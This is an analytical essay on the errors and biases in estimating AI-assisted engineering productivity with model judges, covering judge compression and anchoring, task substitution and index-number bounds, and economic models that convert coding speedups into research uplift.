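Cognition's correction formula predicts users' hours from the judge's hours, with an exponent of 0.923. That exponent doesn't measure compression, which is about how the judge's hours change with the true hours. Given the log correlation of 0.74, predicting the judge's hours from the users' hours would give an exponent of about 0.59 (0.74² ÷ 0.923), if both figures come from the same sessions. At 0.59, splitting an 8-hour change into eight one-hour changes would more than double the total judged hours. Random errors in the users' answers lower the fitted exponent, so the real one is probably between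 0.59 and 1. The 0.8 used here is plausible but was not measured.

### Why balanced errors still bias a total

A judge whose errors average to zero on a logarithmic scale can still get the total wrong. In Cognition's example, a judge predicts 2 hours for a task, and the true time is equally likely to be 1 hour or 4. These errors cancel on a log scale, but the true times average 2.5 hours, so over many such tasks the true total would be 25% higher than the predicted one.

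Cognition uses this effect to explain why its users' total was still 1.4 times the judge's total after correction. If errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, the true total exceeds the predicted one by a factor of e^(*s*²/2), where *s* is the standard deviation of the errors in natural logarithms. About half of Cognition's estimates were within a factor of two, which implies an *s* of about 1.03 and a true total about 1.7 times the predicted one. The effect is therefore large enough to explain the whole difference between the two totals.

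A judge's total can also be too high, so it would be a mistake to multiply every total by 1.4. Cognition fitted its formula so that the users' answers were balanced around each prediction. Another judge's predictions might be balanced around the true time, so that a 2-hour task is estimated at 1 hour or 4 hours equally often. That judge's total would be 25% too high. Without recorded times, Epoch AI can't tell which description fits its judges better.

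This bias cancels in a trend as long as the errors stay the same size. If agents produce changes that are harder to judge, and the errors grow from a factor of two to a factor of three, the bias grows from a factor of 1.25 to 1.67. The estimated growth would be a third too high or a quarter too low, depending on the direction of the bias.

Random errors distort a count of extreme days more. Suppose the work done on each of 100 ordinary days would take 15 hours unaided, and the work done on each of 5 long days would take 50. Only the 5 long days exceed a threshold of 24 hours. If each day's estimate is equally likely to be double or half the true figure, the long days all stay above the threshold, but about 50 ordinary days are judged to take 30 hours, which raises the count to about 55. Real errors are smaller, because a day's total often combines several pull requests whose errors partly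 cancel. But ordinary days greatly outnumber extreme ones, so random errors will usually push more days over the threshold than under it. This effect grows as the work done on ordinary days gets closer to the threshold.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

Adding up many estimates removes only the errors that are independent. Cognition describes its errors as roughly independent and says they cancel as sessions accumulate. But 58% of the variation in its errors is between users, so sessions from the same user tend to have similar errors. Averaging ten sessions from ten different users reduces the typical error to 32% of that for one session, while averaging ten from the same user reduces it only to 79%. This matters little for a company with thousands of customers, but more for a study of 41 contributors. In a trend, lasting differences between people cancel only if the same people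 keep doing the same share of the work.

Judges can also share errors. The log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between Epoch AI's three models show that their estimates aren't random and that the ranking of pull requests doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. All three respond to the same features, but those might be length or polish instead of effort.

A rough calculation suggests that model judges share most of their errors. If two judges made independent errors, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with the truth. Two judges as good as Cognition's, at 0.74, would then correlate at only 0.55 with each other. To reach 0.95 or more, they would have to share about nine-tenths of their error, measured as variance on a log scale. Even if each judge had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, higher than any result so far against staff, users or time logs, they would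 still have to share at least 74% of their error.

Using three judges helps much less than it seems to, because they are likely to share errors. Averaging three judges with independent errors reduces the typical error by 42%, but if they share nine-tenths of the error, the reduction is about 3%. All three models read the same excerpt, follow the same instructions and were probably trained on much of the same public text. If the excerpt gives no hint of a two-day search for a bug, none of them can include that time in its estimate.

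The models' estimates agree much less in scale. On the median pull request, the highest estimate is 2.5 times the lowest, so a claim about the level of effort depends heavily on which model made the estimate. If the same model is nearly always the highest and another nearly always the lowest, the median is just the third model's estimate, and the panel is little better than a single judge.

The gap could also come from different amounts of compression, in which case the three models' estimates would grow at different rates too. Plotting each model's trend separately would show whether they do. If all three trends rose at the same rate, we could rule out errors specific to one model, but not errors they share.

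### Cues that change a verdict

Several experiments have changed what a model reads without changing the right answer. Nearly all of them concern facts, counts or whether code is correct, so they show which cues can influence a model judge, but not by how many hours those cues would change an effort estimate.

*Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* (Çalıklı and Alhamed, 2025) compared ways of asking language models for software effort estimates, including a format in which the request already contains a number of work-hours. The models' answers stayed close to that number in a way that resembled human anchoring.

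Stronger models may be less affected by anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found milder anchoring in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, though no remedy removed it completely. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested more recent models on 50 factual quantities. Before answering, each model saw a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, described in the prompt as the output of a random-number generator. The number barely changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave answers about 2.2 times as high after the high number as after the low one, almost the full ratio between the two numbers.

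This is only partly reassuring, because the stronger models could often recall the answers and so didn't need the anchor. No model can recall how long a pull request would have taken by hand, so a model's confidence should be low when it estimates effort. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Owusu and Feldman found that models resist anchors when their confidence is high and are susceptible to them when it is low, whether or not their answers are right. Giving a model the material to be judged may not prevent anchoring either. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that a number in the prompt changed how many errors models counted in short passages.

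Epoch AI's prompt gives 0.3, 2.5, 14 and 40 hours as examples of a correctly formatted answer, and says that a difficult 60-line change can take a day. These figures are the same for every pull request, so they don't directly favour recent work, but they add to the compression if they pull short estimates up and long ones down. But *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that a few example tasks with known scores helped models match the project team's effort scale, and that for most models the examples worked best when they covered a wide range. Researchers who use examples should keep the same ones for the whole period, since changing them could change the scale.

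A number or other hint about effort that comes with the work is harder to control. A pull request's description might say that a fix "took two days", or call a large feature a quick change. If engineers used to write those descriptions and agents now write them, the hints will have changed too.

Descriptions can influence a model that evaluates code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked models whether programs were correct, then repeated the test after superficial edits. When they added comments that misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. Adding the comment "correct code" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more likely to accept both working and broken programs. Adding unused functions made GPT-4o more likely to reject correct Python programs and Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to accept incorrect ones. These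 models are now old, and current ones may not react as strongly.

Labels can change a model's judgment even when the code stays the same. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed a model two programs, one correct and one not, with a note about each. When the note called the first program a refined revision, the small model Qwen3-4B chose it 9 to 12 percentage points more often on code-writing and code-repair tasks, whether or not it was correct. The same label made almost no difference when the model chose between two software tests. When the note described the first answer as extended and highly detailed, the model chose it less often on all three kinds of task, by 2 to 16 points. So describing an answer as longer doesn't always make a model more likely to choose it. A model estimating hours could still respond to length differently, since it may rate a long answer as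 worse but also as more work.

Zhao and colleagues also tested labels about who wrote the code. Saying that the first program came from the judge's own model family changed Qwen3-4B's choices by less than 2 points on code-writing tasks, and naming a well-known AI model changed them by less than 3. Because the labels were only text, the experiment doesn't show how a judge's choices change when the code itself resembles its own.

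A judge's reaction to code in its own style could affect Epoch AI's data, because GPT-5.5 is one of the judges and contributors to the Codex repository have used OpenAI's own agent. A model might give such code too many hours because it looks thorough, or too few because it looks easy. Commit messages can also name an AI tool as a co-author. The prompt tells the judge to imagine an engineer without AI, but it doesn't say to ignore such signs. Epoch AI could check for this bias in the estimates it already has. If GPT-5.5's estimates rose or fell relative to those of Claude and Gemini as agents wrote more of the code, its reaction to its own style would be a likely cause. The comparison would miss any reaction to AI-written code that all three models share.

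Hindsight bias, which could make a finished bug fix look too easy, seems less of a concern. Jhang told models how everyday situations had turned out and asked how likely those outcomes would have seemed beforehand. Four of the tested set-ups gave slightly lower probabilities than when they didn't know the outcome, whereas people tend to give higher ones. The experiment didn't test judgments about code, but it gives no reason to assume that models share this human bias.

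Asking for several estimates at once does not reliably reduce anchoring. Jhang asked each model for five weighted estimates instead of one, which greatly reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B but increased it in gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. In a later test on probability problems, asking for weights made the answers 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate.

### When the judge changes

Measuring a trend requires using the same judge throughout. The estimates from Epoch AI's three models differ in scale by about as much as many of the changes researchers hope to detect, so a study that scored 2025 with one model and 2026 with another could show a large rise or fall where there was none.

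Switching to a better judge partway through a series can create a false trend. Suppose a newer model compresses less, with an exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.8. It would estimate 6.5 hours for an 8-hour change, where the old model estimated 5.3. If researchers switched models at the new year, the estimated effort for work made up of such changes would jump by 23%, even if the work itself stayed the same. Epoch AI avoided this by using the same three models for the whole period. Anyone who extends the series with newer models will have to rescore the old pull requests with them.

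Using the same model name throughout a study may not guarantee that the judge stays the same. Jhang notes that the identifiers in the study record which model was requested, and that changes on the provider's side could go unnoticed. A study that scores each month's work as it arrives is more exposed to such changes than one that scores everything at once.

Replacing the judge may also change the estimates of how long work takes people without AI. Language models learn how long tasks take from what people write, and engineers increasingly write about work they did with AI. An engineer may report building a feature in an afternoon without mentioning that an agent wrote most of it. A model trained on many such reports would estimate that the feature takes an afternoon by hand. If a newer judge estimated 20 hours for work that an older one estimated at 30, switching to it would make the team's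 current output look a third smaller.

Some evidence suggests that models learn how long tasks take from human writing. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how many seconds they would need for a task. Typical estimates from GPT-5 and GPT-4o were four to six times too long, and closer to the time a person might take. Learning from human writing could also push estimates up, because people who praise an AI tool often say that the job would have taken weeks by hand, and published totals of judged hours may end up in training data. It is therefore uncertain which way estimates will drift, though undisclosed use of AI seems likely to pull them down.

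Using one judge for the whole period prevents most of this distortion in the trend, because any mistaken idea of human speed applies equally to old and new work. Old and new work still aren't exactly comparable, because the Codex repository is public and the judges may have been trained on its early pull requests but not the latest ones. This probably matters little, since the repository doesn't record how many hours the work took.

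### Effects on a level, a trend and a ratio

The ratio in the last column is the time savings factor, which also depends on how well researchers measured the time spent with AI.

| Error | Level | Trend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates too high by the same factor | Too high by that factor | Cancels, except in the share of days above a fixed threshold | Too high by that factor |
| Compression | Too high for short tasks, too low for long ones | Too low if tasks get longer, too high if they get shorter | Too high for short tasks, too low for long ones |
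| Random errors balanced on a log scale | Total too low or too high, depending on whether true times or estimates are the balanced ones | Cancels if the errors stay the same size | Same bias as the total |
| Errors that all judges share | Remain however many judges take part | Cancel only if they stay constant | Remain however many judges take part |
| Numbers fixed in the prompt | Pulled towards those numbers | Cancel, apart from any compression they add | Pulled in the same direction as the level |
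| Cues in descriptions, comments and labels | Too high or too low | Wrong if the cues become more or less common | Too high or too low |
| Reaction to the judge's own style | Direction unknown | Wrong if agents write a growing share of the code | Direction unknown |
| New judge partway through | Moves to the new judge's scale | False jump unless the new judge also scores the old work | Not comparable before and after |
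| AI-assisted times in the training data | Probably too low | Cancels with one judge throughout; otherwise growth probably looks too low | Probably too low |

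## When the mix of work changes

Even if a judge made none of these errors and estimated exactly how long each piece of work would have taken without AI, its totals could still greatly overstate how much more people get done. Judged hours measure today's output by the labour it would have required before AI, and people with AI choose work that they would once have thought took too much labour to be worth doing.

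### An example with an accurate judge

A developer without AI spends a 40-hour week on 10 core tasks of 4 hours each. Small side tools, such as a page that plots test results, would take 10 hours each, so the developer builds none. With AI, a core task takes 2 hours and a side tool takes half an hour. The developer now does 15 core tasks in 30 hours and builds 20 tools in the other 10.

An accurate judge would estimate 60 hours for the core tasks (15 × 4) and 200 for the tools (20 × 10), for a total of 260 judged hours, 6.5 times the old 40. Spread evenly over five working days, that is 52 hours a day, which puts each day in Epoch AI's top band of 48 hours or more. Yet the developer does core tasks only twice as fast as before, since the old week's 10 would now take 20 hours instead of 40.

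The developer's real gain depends on how much the tools are worth. One way to value them is by the core work the developer gave up to build them. Each tool took half an hour, which is enough time for a quarter of a core task. A developer who divides the week well builds tools until the next one would be worth less than that, so the 20th tool is worth about a quarter of a core task, or 1 hour of unaided work. If all 20 are worth that much, the week's output is worth 60 + 20 = 80 unaided hours, twice the old output.

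The earlier tools may be worth more, because a developer would build the most useful ones first. A tool that finds the cause of a recurring crash might be worth as much as a core task, while the 20th might only tidy up a chart. But before AI, a tool took 10 hours to build, as long as two and a half core tasks, and the developer never built one, so presumably even the best was worth no more than 10 hours of unaided work. The 20 tools are therefore worth between 20 and 200 hours in total, and the week's output is between 2 and 6.5 times the old output.

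If the value of the 20 tools falls in a straight line from 10 hours for the first to 1 hour for the last, they are worth 110 hours in total, and output is 4.25 times what it was before. If four tools are worth 4 hours each and the other 16 are worth 1 hour each, output is only 2.3 times what it was before. Judged hours total 260 in both cases.

A trend can be even more misleading. Suppose that a year later each tool takes 15 minutes to build instead of 30, and the developer builds 40 in the same 10 hours while doing the same core tasks as before. Judged hours rise 77%, from 260 to 460. But the developer could have built the extra 20 tools a year earlier in half an hour each and chose not to, so each is worth at most 1 hour of unaided work. Together they add at most 20 hours to output that was already worth at least 80, so the value of the output rises by at most 25%.

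### Old prices and new prices

Economists face the same problem when they measure how much consumption has grown after prices have changed. Here, the hours a task takes serve as its price.

| | Hours needed without AI | Hours needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old week: 10 core tasks | 40 | 20 |
| New week: 15 core tasks and 20 tools | 260 | 40 |
| New week ÷ old week | 6.5 | 2 |

A *quantity index* compares two baskets of goods at one fixed set of prices. People tend to buy more of the goods that have become cheap, and those goods get more weight at old prices than at new ones. An index at old prices (a Laspeyres index) therefore usually shows more growth than one at new prices (a Paasche index). Comparing total judged hours over time gives an index at old prices, which is the 6.5 in the table.

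A *price index* instead compares the cost of one fixed basket at two sets of prices. The old week's basket now takes 20 hours instead of 40, and the new week's basket takes 40 hours instead of the 260 it would have taken before. The factors are again 2 and 6.5 because the developer works 40 hours in both weeks.

METR applied this reasoning to AI in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. Its "uplift on old tasks" is the time that people's pre-AI tasks took by hand, divided by the time the same tasks would take with AI. Its "uplift on new tasks" is the same ratio for the tasks people choose now. The true gain in value should lie between them:

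uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that people divide a fixed amount of time to get the most value from it and that AI makes no task slower. It also assumes that value grows in proportion to the work, so that doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value.

Both bounds follow from the options the developer turned down. With AI, the developer could have done 20 core tasks in 40 hours, twice the old week's work. The developer chose 15 core tasks and 20 tools instead, so the new week must be worth at least twice as much as the old one. Without AI, the developer could have spent 40 hours on 1/6.5 of the new week's work, or about 2.3 core tasks and 3.1 tools. The developer chose 10 core tasks instead, so the old week must be worth at least 1/6.5 as much as the new one, and the gain is at most 6.5-fold.

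The bounds are close together when AI only slightly changes how long tasks take relative to each other. In METR's example, an engineer divides the day equally between documents and pull requests. If AI doubles the speed of pull requests, the uplift is 1.33 on old tasks and 1.5 on new ones. If AI makes them five times as fast, the bounds are 1.67 and 3, and the gain in value is 2.24.

That 2.24 equals the geometric mean of the two bounds (the square root of 1.67 × 3) because of METR's formula for value, the square root of documents times pull requests. Under this formula, a day without any pull requests is worth nothing, so a developer with such preferences would have built at least some tools before AI. For entirely new work, using the geometric mean as a compromise between the bounds is therefore just a convention. It would give 3.6 for the developer with the side tools.

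### Cadillac tasks

The upper bound can be so high that it is useless. If each side tool would have taken 100 hours by hand instead of 10, judged hours would total 2,060, or 51.5 times the old week, even though the developer would have made the same things. METR calls work a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and if it is worth much less than the time it would have taken by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill show that such tasks can inflate the uplift on new tasks without limit.

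One of the two says he began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each might have taken him months by hand. But earlier AI tools had already reduced the effort, and he still hadn't thought the apps worth building, which suggests they weren't worth much to him.

Sorting the work into categories doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks within each category can change too. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude conversations weighted its time savings by the mix of tasks in people's jobs before AI, and METR puts the resulting productivity gain at about 17%. METR thinks this figure is probably too high, even though weighting by the old mix should give a lower bound. Its reason is that the fivefold time savings behind the figure came from the particular things people asked Claude to do, and people may have moved towards whatever Claude speeds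 up most within each category. A study of code that held bug fixes at their 2024 share of the work would have the same difficulty, because engineers may now fix many bugs they would once have left alone.

The bounds also depend on people dividing their time well. METR notes that people decide based on how much they believe AI saves them, which may be wrong, and that they may use AI on a task now to learn how to use it later. Employees may also pursue something other than the most valuable work. METR adds that the inequality could reverse if such factors are strong enough.

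### How much work would not have been done otherwise

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation and tests, larger versions of projects, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Anthropic also classified transcripts from its coding agent and found that 8.6% of the tasks were "papercut" fixes, small improvements such as terminal shortcuts or tidier code that staff said they would usually put off.

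The 27% figure is less precise than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked what share of work "no one would have done" without Claude, and offered five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, someone who did no such work and chose the lowest range was counted as 10%. Staff also knew their answers weren't anonymous, and the models they used are now old.

The question also didn't specify whether a share of work meant time, tasks or output. In the worked example, the side tools take up 25% of the developer's time but account for 57% of the tasks and 77% of the judged hours. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of their time, the share of judged hours that went to new work could have been far above 27%.

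One member of METR's staff assessed eight pull requests, and METR found that 3.5 of them were work the person wouldn't have done without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If that work had been worth nothing, the total would have been 1.9 times what it should have been. Eight pull requests from one person can't establish a typical figure, but they show that the share can be large even for someone whose job is to study this problem.

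If work that people wouldn't otherwise have done made up a rising share of judged hours, the total would grow even if the work they would have done anyway stayed constant. For example, a rise in that share from 27% to 47% would increase the total by 38%. These two published shares come from different people and different questions, so they aren't evidence that the share has risen.

Researchers can ask workers about value directly. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much longer their current tasks would have taken without AI and how much more value they produced with it. One of the value questions asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, so they could imagine doing different work. The median answers were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question. Task substitution would produce a gap in this direction,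 but the size of the gap is uncertain because two of the value questions should have given about the same answer and didn't.

### Larger requests to Codex

The requests people make to Codex have also changed. Johnston and colleagues found that 2.1% of individual users in December 2025 made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours unaided. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share with at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

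These figures fit the worked example, in which the developer starts asking for tools that would have taken ten hours to build once they take only half an hour. They are good evidence that people now hand over larger jobs, but they don't show that people produce 12 times as much, or that the larger jobs are worth their estimated hours. The estimates also cover everything people asked for, whether or not Codex completed it.

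Part of the rise could come from people using Codex more often. If 1 request in 100 is large, someone who makes 10 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one large request, and someone who makes 50 has about a 39% chance. The share of users who make a large request could therefore quadruple while the mix of requests stayed the same. The share of all requests that are large would not rise just because people made more requests.

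The users changed too. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and according to OpenAI, the number of individual users who were not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. The estimates come from a random 0.1% of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data, so the sample changed along with the user base. This could have raised or lowered the result, since newcomers might ask for a whole app or only a small edit.

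The eight-hour threshold is also largely untested. Johnston and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5-mini, and checked it on 1,000 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. This suggests the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, but competition problems are too short and self-contained to show whether it can recognise a full day's work.

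### Who contributes, and what they work on

Averages can also change because different people are contributing. Suppose ten engineers average 10 judged hours a day, and then five designers start merging small fixes worth 1 hour a day each. The average falls from 10 to 7, although nobody is doing less. Epoch AI avoids much of this problem by following only the 41 people with write access. But a project may give write access to the people who contribute most, and people who have left may no longer be listed as having it. Repeating the analysis with only the people who were active in both 2025 and 2026 would show how much of the rise comes from changes in the group.

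People also choose tasks because AI does them well. In METR's late-2025 trial, developers submitted tasks before learning whether they could use AI on them. Between 30% and 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. Such tasks are missing from the trial, but a model judge would estimate them at the full 20 hours.

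This selection means that a trial and a set of judged hours can give different results even if both are accurate. Suppose the developer in the worked example joins a trial with an even chance of having to work by hand. A side tool will then take 5.25 hours on average and a core task 3, so the developer should submit only tools worth at least 1.75 core tasks. That would probably leave most of the 20 tools out of the trial. METR says the tasks in its trials were probably chosen as if the time they required were somewhere between the time needed before AI and the time needed with it. A trial can remove this choice by giving everyone the same task, as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), but its result then applies only to that task.

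AI can also change how people do a task they would have done anyway. Some developers in the late-2025 trial said they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests when they could use AI. If an agent adds 3 hours' worth of tests to a 5-hour fix, those tests may be worth anything from very little to more than 3 hours.

Some new work exists because an agent made a mistake. Suppose an agent writes a feature judged to be 10 hours of work, and a week later the team merges a 3-hour fix for a fault that an engineer working by hand would not have introduced. The judged total is 13 hours, but the result is only 10 hours of work. Epoch AI gives its judge models one pull request at a time, so they can't exclude such repairs.

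*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of coding, tickets and meetings from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, a larger share of their code updates needed revisions, and reviews took longer. Epoch AI's totals leave out revisions made before a merge, so this finding makes repairs after a merge more plausible but doesn't show how many there are. Some Anthropic staff reported spending more time on certain tasks with Claude because they had to debug and clean up its code.

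The survey also found people working outside their speciality, such as server programmers building user interfaces. Suppose an interface would take a specialist 8 hours by hand and a server programmer 30, but the programmer builds it with AI in 4. An accurate judge estimating the time for a skilled engineer would give 8 hours, for a time savings factor of 2. That factor is right if a specialist would otherwise have built the interface, but the true factor is 7.5 if the programmer would have built it by hand. If nobody would have built it, this is another case of task substitution.

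This can also distort a trend. Judges overestimate effort partly because people specialise. As people take on more unfamiliar work, that part of the overestimate should shrink, and could become an underestimate.

### Why new work should not count for nothing

A cautious estimate that counts only the work people would have done anyway treats the time spent on other work as wasted. In the worked example, it counts 15 core tasks, worth 60 unaided hours, or 1.5 times the old output. But the developer could have done 20 core tasks that week and chose to spend 10 of the hours on tools instead. Those hours may have been wasted, but that shouldn't be the default assumption. Subtracting Anthropic's 27% or METR's 47% from a total makes the same assumption.

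In research, the new work may be the most valuable part. Anthropic's pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, used its coding agent mainly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem. If 19 of 20 attempts fail but one finds a better training method, the set can be worth far more than the time it took. A survey that asked only whether the work would have happened without AI would not distinguish these experiments from new work of little value, such as an unused dashboard.

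New work can even be worth more than its judged hours. The upper bound holds only if people without AI had good reason to leave a job undone, but they may have misjudged its value or found it dull. Anthropic's staff said 44% of their work with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves, and some said Claude helped them start things they would otherwise have put off. If a team had avoided a tedious cleanup for years and everyone lost an hour a week as a result, doing it might save more than the 40 hours it would have taken by hand.

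The lower figure can also be too low if it values an experiment by the engineer's time alone. An extra experiment may take an engineer half an hour to set up and then occupy a large group of chips for a day. If the team chose the experiment sensibly over other uses of those chips, they expected the result to be worth the computing power as well as the half hour.

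## From engineering hours to the speed of research

Suppose AI makes a research team four times as productive at coding, even after correcting for the judge's errors and for side tools of little value. The speed of the team's research still depends on its members' other work and on how much computing power they have for experiments.

### The rest of the work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI to divide AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Coding belongs mostly to the building phase. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave agents more of every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

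Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run. If an experiment needs two days of coding, five days of computing and one day of interpretation, coding four times as fast shortens it from 8 days to 6.5, making it only 1.23 times as fast overall. The researcher can start other experiments during the five days of computing, but only if chips are available and those experiments don't depend on the first result.

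Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who discussed these limits. The main constraint on small experiments tends to be the time it takes to code them, so faster coding would allow many more. Large experiments depend more on computing power, and small ones can't always replace them because some methods work only at a large scale. For example, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

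OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. The number of experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown substantially, so faster coding may explain only part of the rise.

Even within engineering, an average gain can hide large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. A project waiting for one of those tasks gains little from fast checks on training runs.

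### Time shares before and after AI

To calculate the gain on all of a researcher's work from a gain on coding, one has to know what share of their time they spend coding. The result depends on whether that share is from before they used AI or from now.

METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for half the day. If a researcher without AI spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else, and AI makes coding four times as fast, the same work takes 5 + 20 = 25 hours. The researcher is then 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6 times as fast. If a colleague who already uses AI spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else, the code would have taken 80 hours by hand and the whole week's work 100 hours. The colleague is therefore 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 times as fast as without AI.

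Both researchers code four times as fast with AI, but the first spent half their time coding before AI, while the colleague spends half their time coding now. Without AI, coding would take up 80% of the time needed for the colleague's current work. If one person spent half their time coding both before and after adopting AI, the uplift would be 1.6 on their old tasks and 2.5 on their new ones. Under METR's square-root formula, the value of their work would rise by a factor of exactly 2.

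A time savings factor applies to today's work, so it should be combined with the shares of time researchers spend on each kind of work today. Combining it with a survey of how researchers spent their time in 2023 would mix the two calculations.

If research always needs code and other work in the same proportion, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI also limits how much they can gain from faster coding. If coding took half their time, even instant coding would only double their output. A larger gain is possible only if extra code can replace some of the other work, for instance by letting a researcher test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

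### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa used several models to estimate researchers' uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. The simplest is a *Cobb-Douglas* function, a standard economic formula for output that depends on two inputs:

output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. If *β* is 0.5 and AI doesn't help with other work, output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

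In a Cobb-Douglas function, the best share of time to spend on coding never changes. Kwa also used a more general formula in which it can. Its *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, describes how easily code can replace other work. At *σ* = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportion. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values extra code replaces other work more easily. An eightfold rise in code would then mean the following:

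| *σ* | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because people in the model move their time to wherever it is most valuable. If code is a poor replacement for other work, they spend less time coding, so total code can rise eightfold only if each hour of coding produces far more code. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup gives the same total. Kwa rejects the top row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

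This stability is partly luck, because the effect of *σ* nearly cancels when the rise in code is close to *e*², or 7.39, and 8 happens to be close to that. For a 30-fold rise, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.5 at *σ* = 0.5 and 8.5 at *σ* = 2. The result also depends heavily on *β*, which Kwa based on what people thought reasonable. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 2 if coding took only a third of researchers' time before AI, and 1.7 if it took a quarter.

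AI may also help less with the code that matters most. Kwa modelled this by setting the speedup on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took 70% of coding time before AI, the eightfold rise implies speedups of 13.8 on low-stakes code and 2.4 on high-stakes code, and an uplift of 2.39. Low-stakes shares between 30% and 90% give uplifts from 2.33 to 2.66.

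All these results assume that code is as good and as concise as it was before AI. If code is now 1.83 times as long, as in METR's early-2025 trial, the uplift in the model with two kinds of code falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa adds that researchers may write barely useful code, or code more because coding has become fun. Allowing for these effects, Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

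Others at METR disagree. One colleague finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has almost no value, the real rise is about 2.7-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is only 1.6-fold.

Commenters also argued that much of the new code may be for products such as Claude Code, which can earn Anthropic money without speeding up its research, and that staff may write more code because it is such a visible measure of work. One commenter objected that the case for the extra code being valuable rests on the assumption that people divide their time well. Someone who doubts that code can replace so much other work could instead conclude that people are dividing their time badly. A programmer who uses agents reported that they make product ideas easier to test, but that good ideas turn up about as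 often as before.

These objections apply to judged hours too, although a good judge would at least discount long-winded code. Total judged hours per person measure how much code people produce, as line counts do, while the time savings factor measures how fast they produce it. As *σ* goes from 0.5 to 2, an eightfold rise in production gives an uplift between 2.75 and 2.91, while an eightfold speedup gives one between 2.2 and 4.5. Total judged hours are the better starting point because the result depends less on *σ*, provided people divide their time reasonably well.

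### Faster workers and more workers

Kwa's uplift of 2.83 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast. Redwood Research calls this *serial* acceleration. A company's serial acceleration is 4 if it would be just as well off without AI but with technical staff who could work four hours for every hour that passes, in meetings and reading as well as coding, without burning out. *Parallel* acceleration compares AI with hiring, and is 4 if the company would be just as well off with four times as many similar staff and no AI.

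Redwood Research considers a parallel acceleration much less useful than a serial one of the same size. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a day, and each step depends on the result of the one before. One researcher working ten times as fast finishes in a day. Ten researchers working at normal speed still need ten days, though some could work on other projects in the meantime. They also have to keep one another informed.

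Judged hours don't distinguish between doing more work in parallel and doing the same work faster. Ten agents that each write a separate 3-hour script add up to 30 judged hours, and so does one agent that solves a 30-hour problem in an afternoon. Many agents at AI companies work in parallel. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If the parts of that work didn't depend on each other, the agents are more like extra staff than faster staff.

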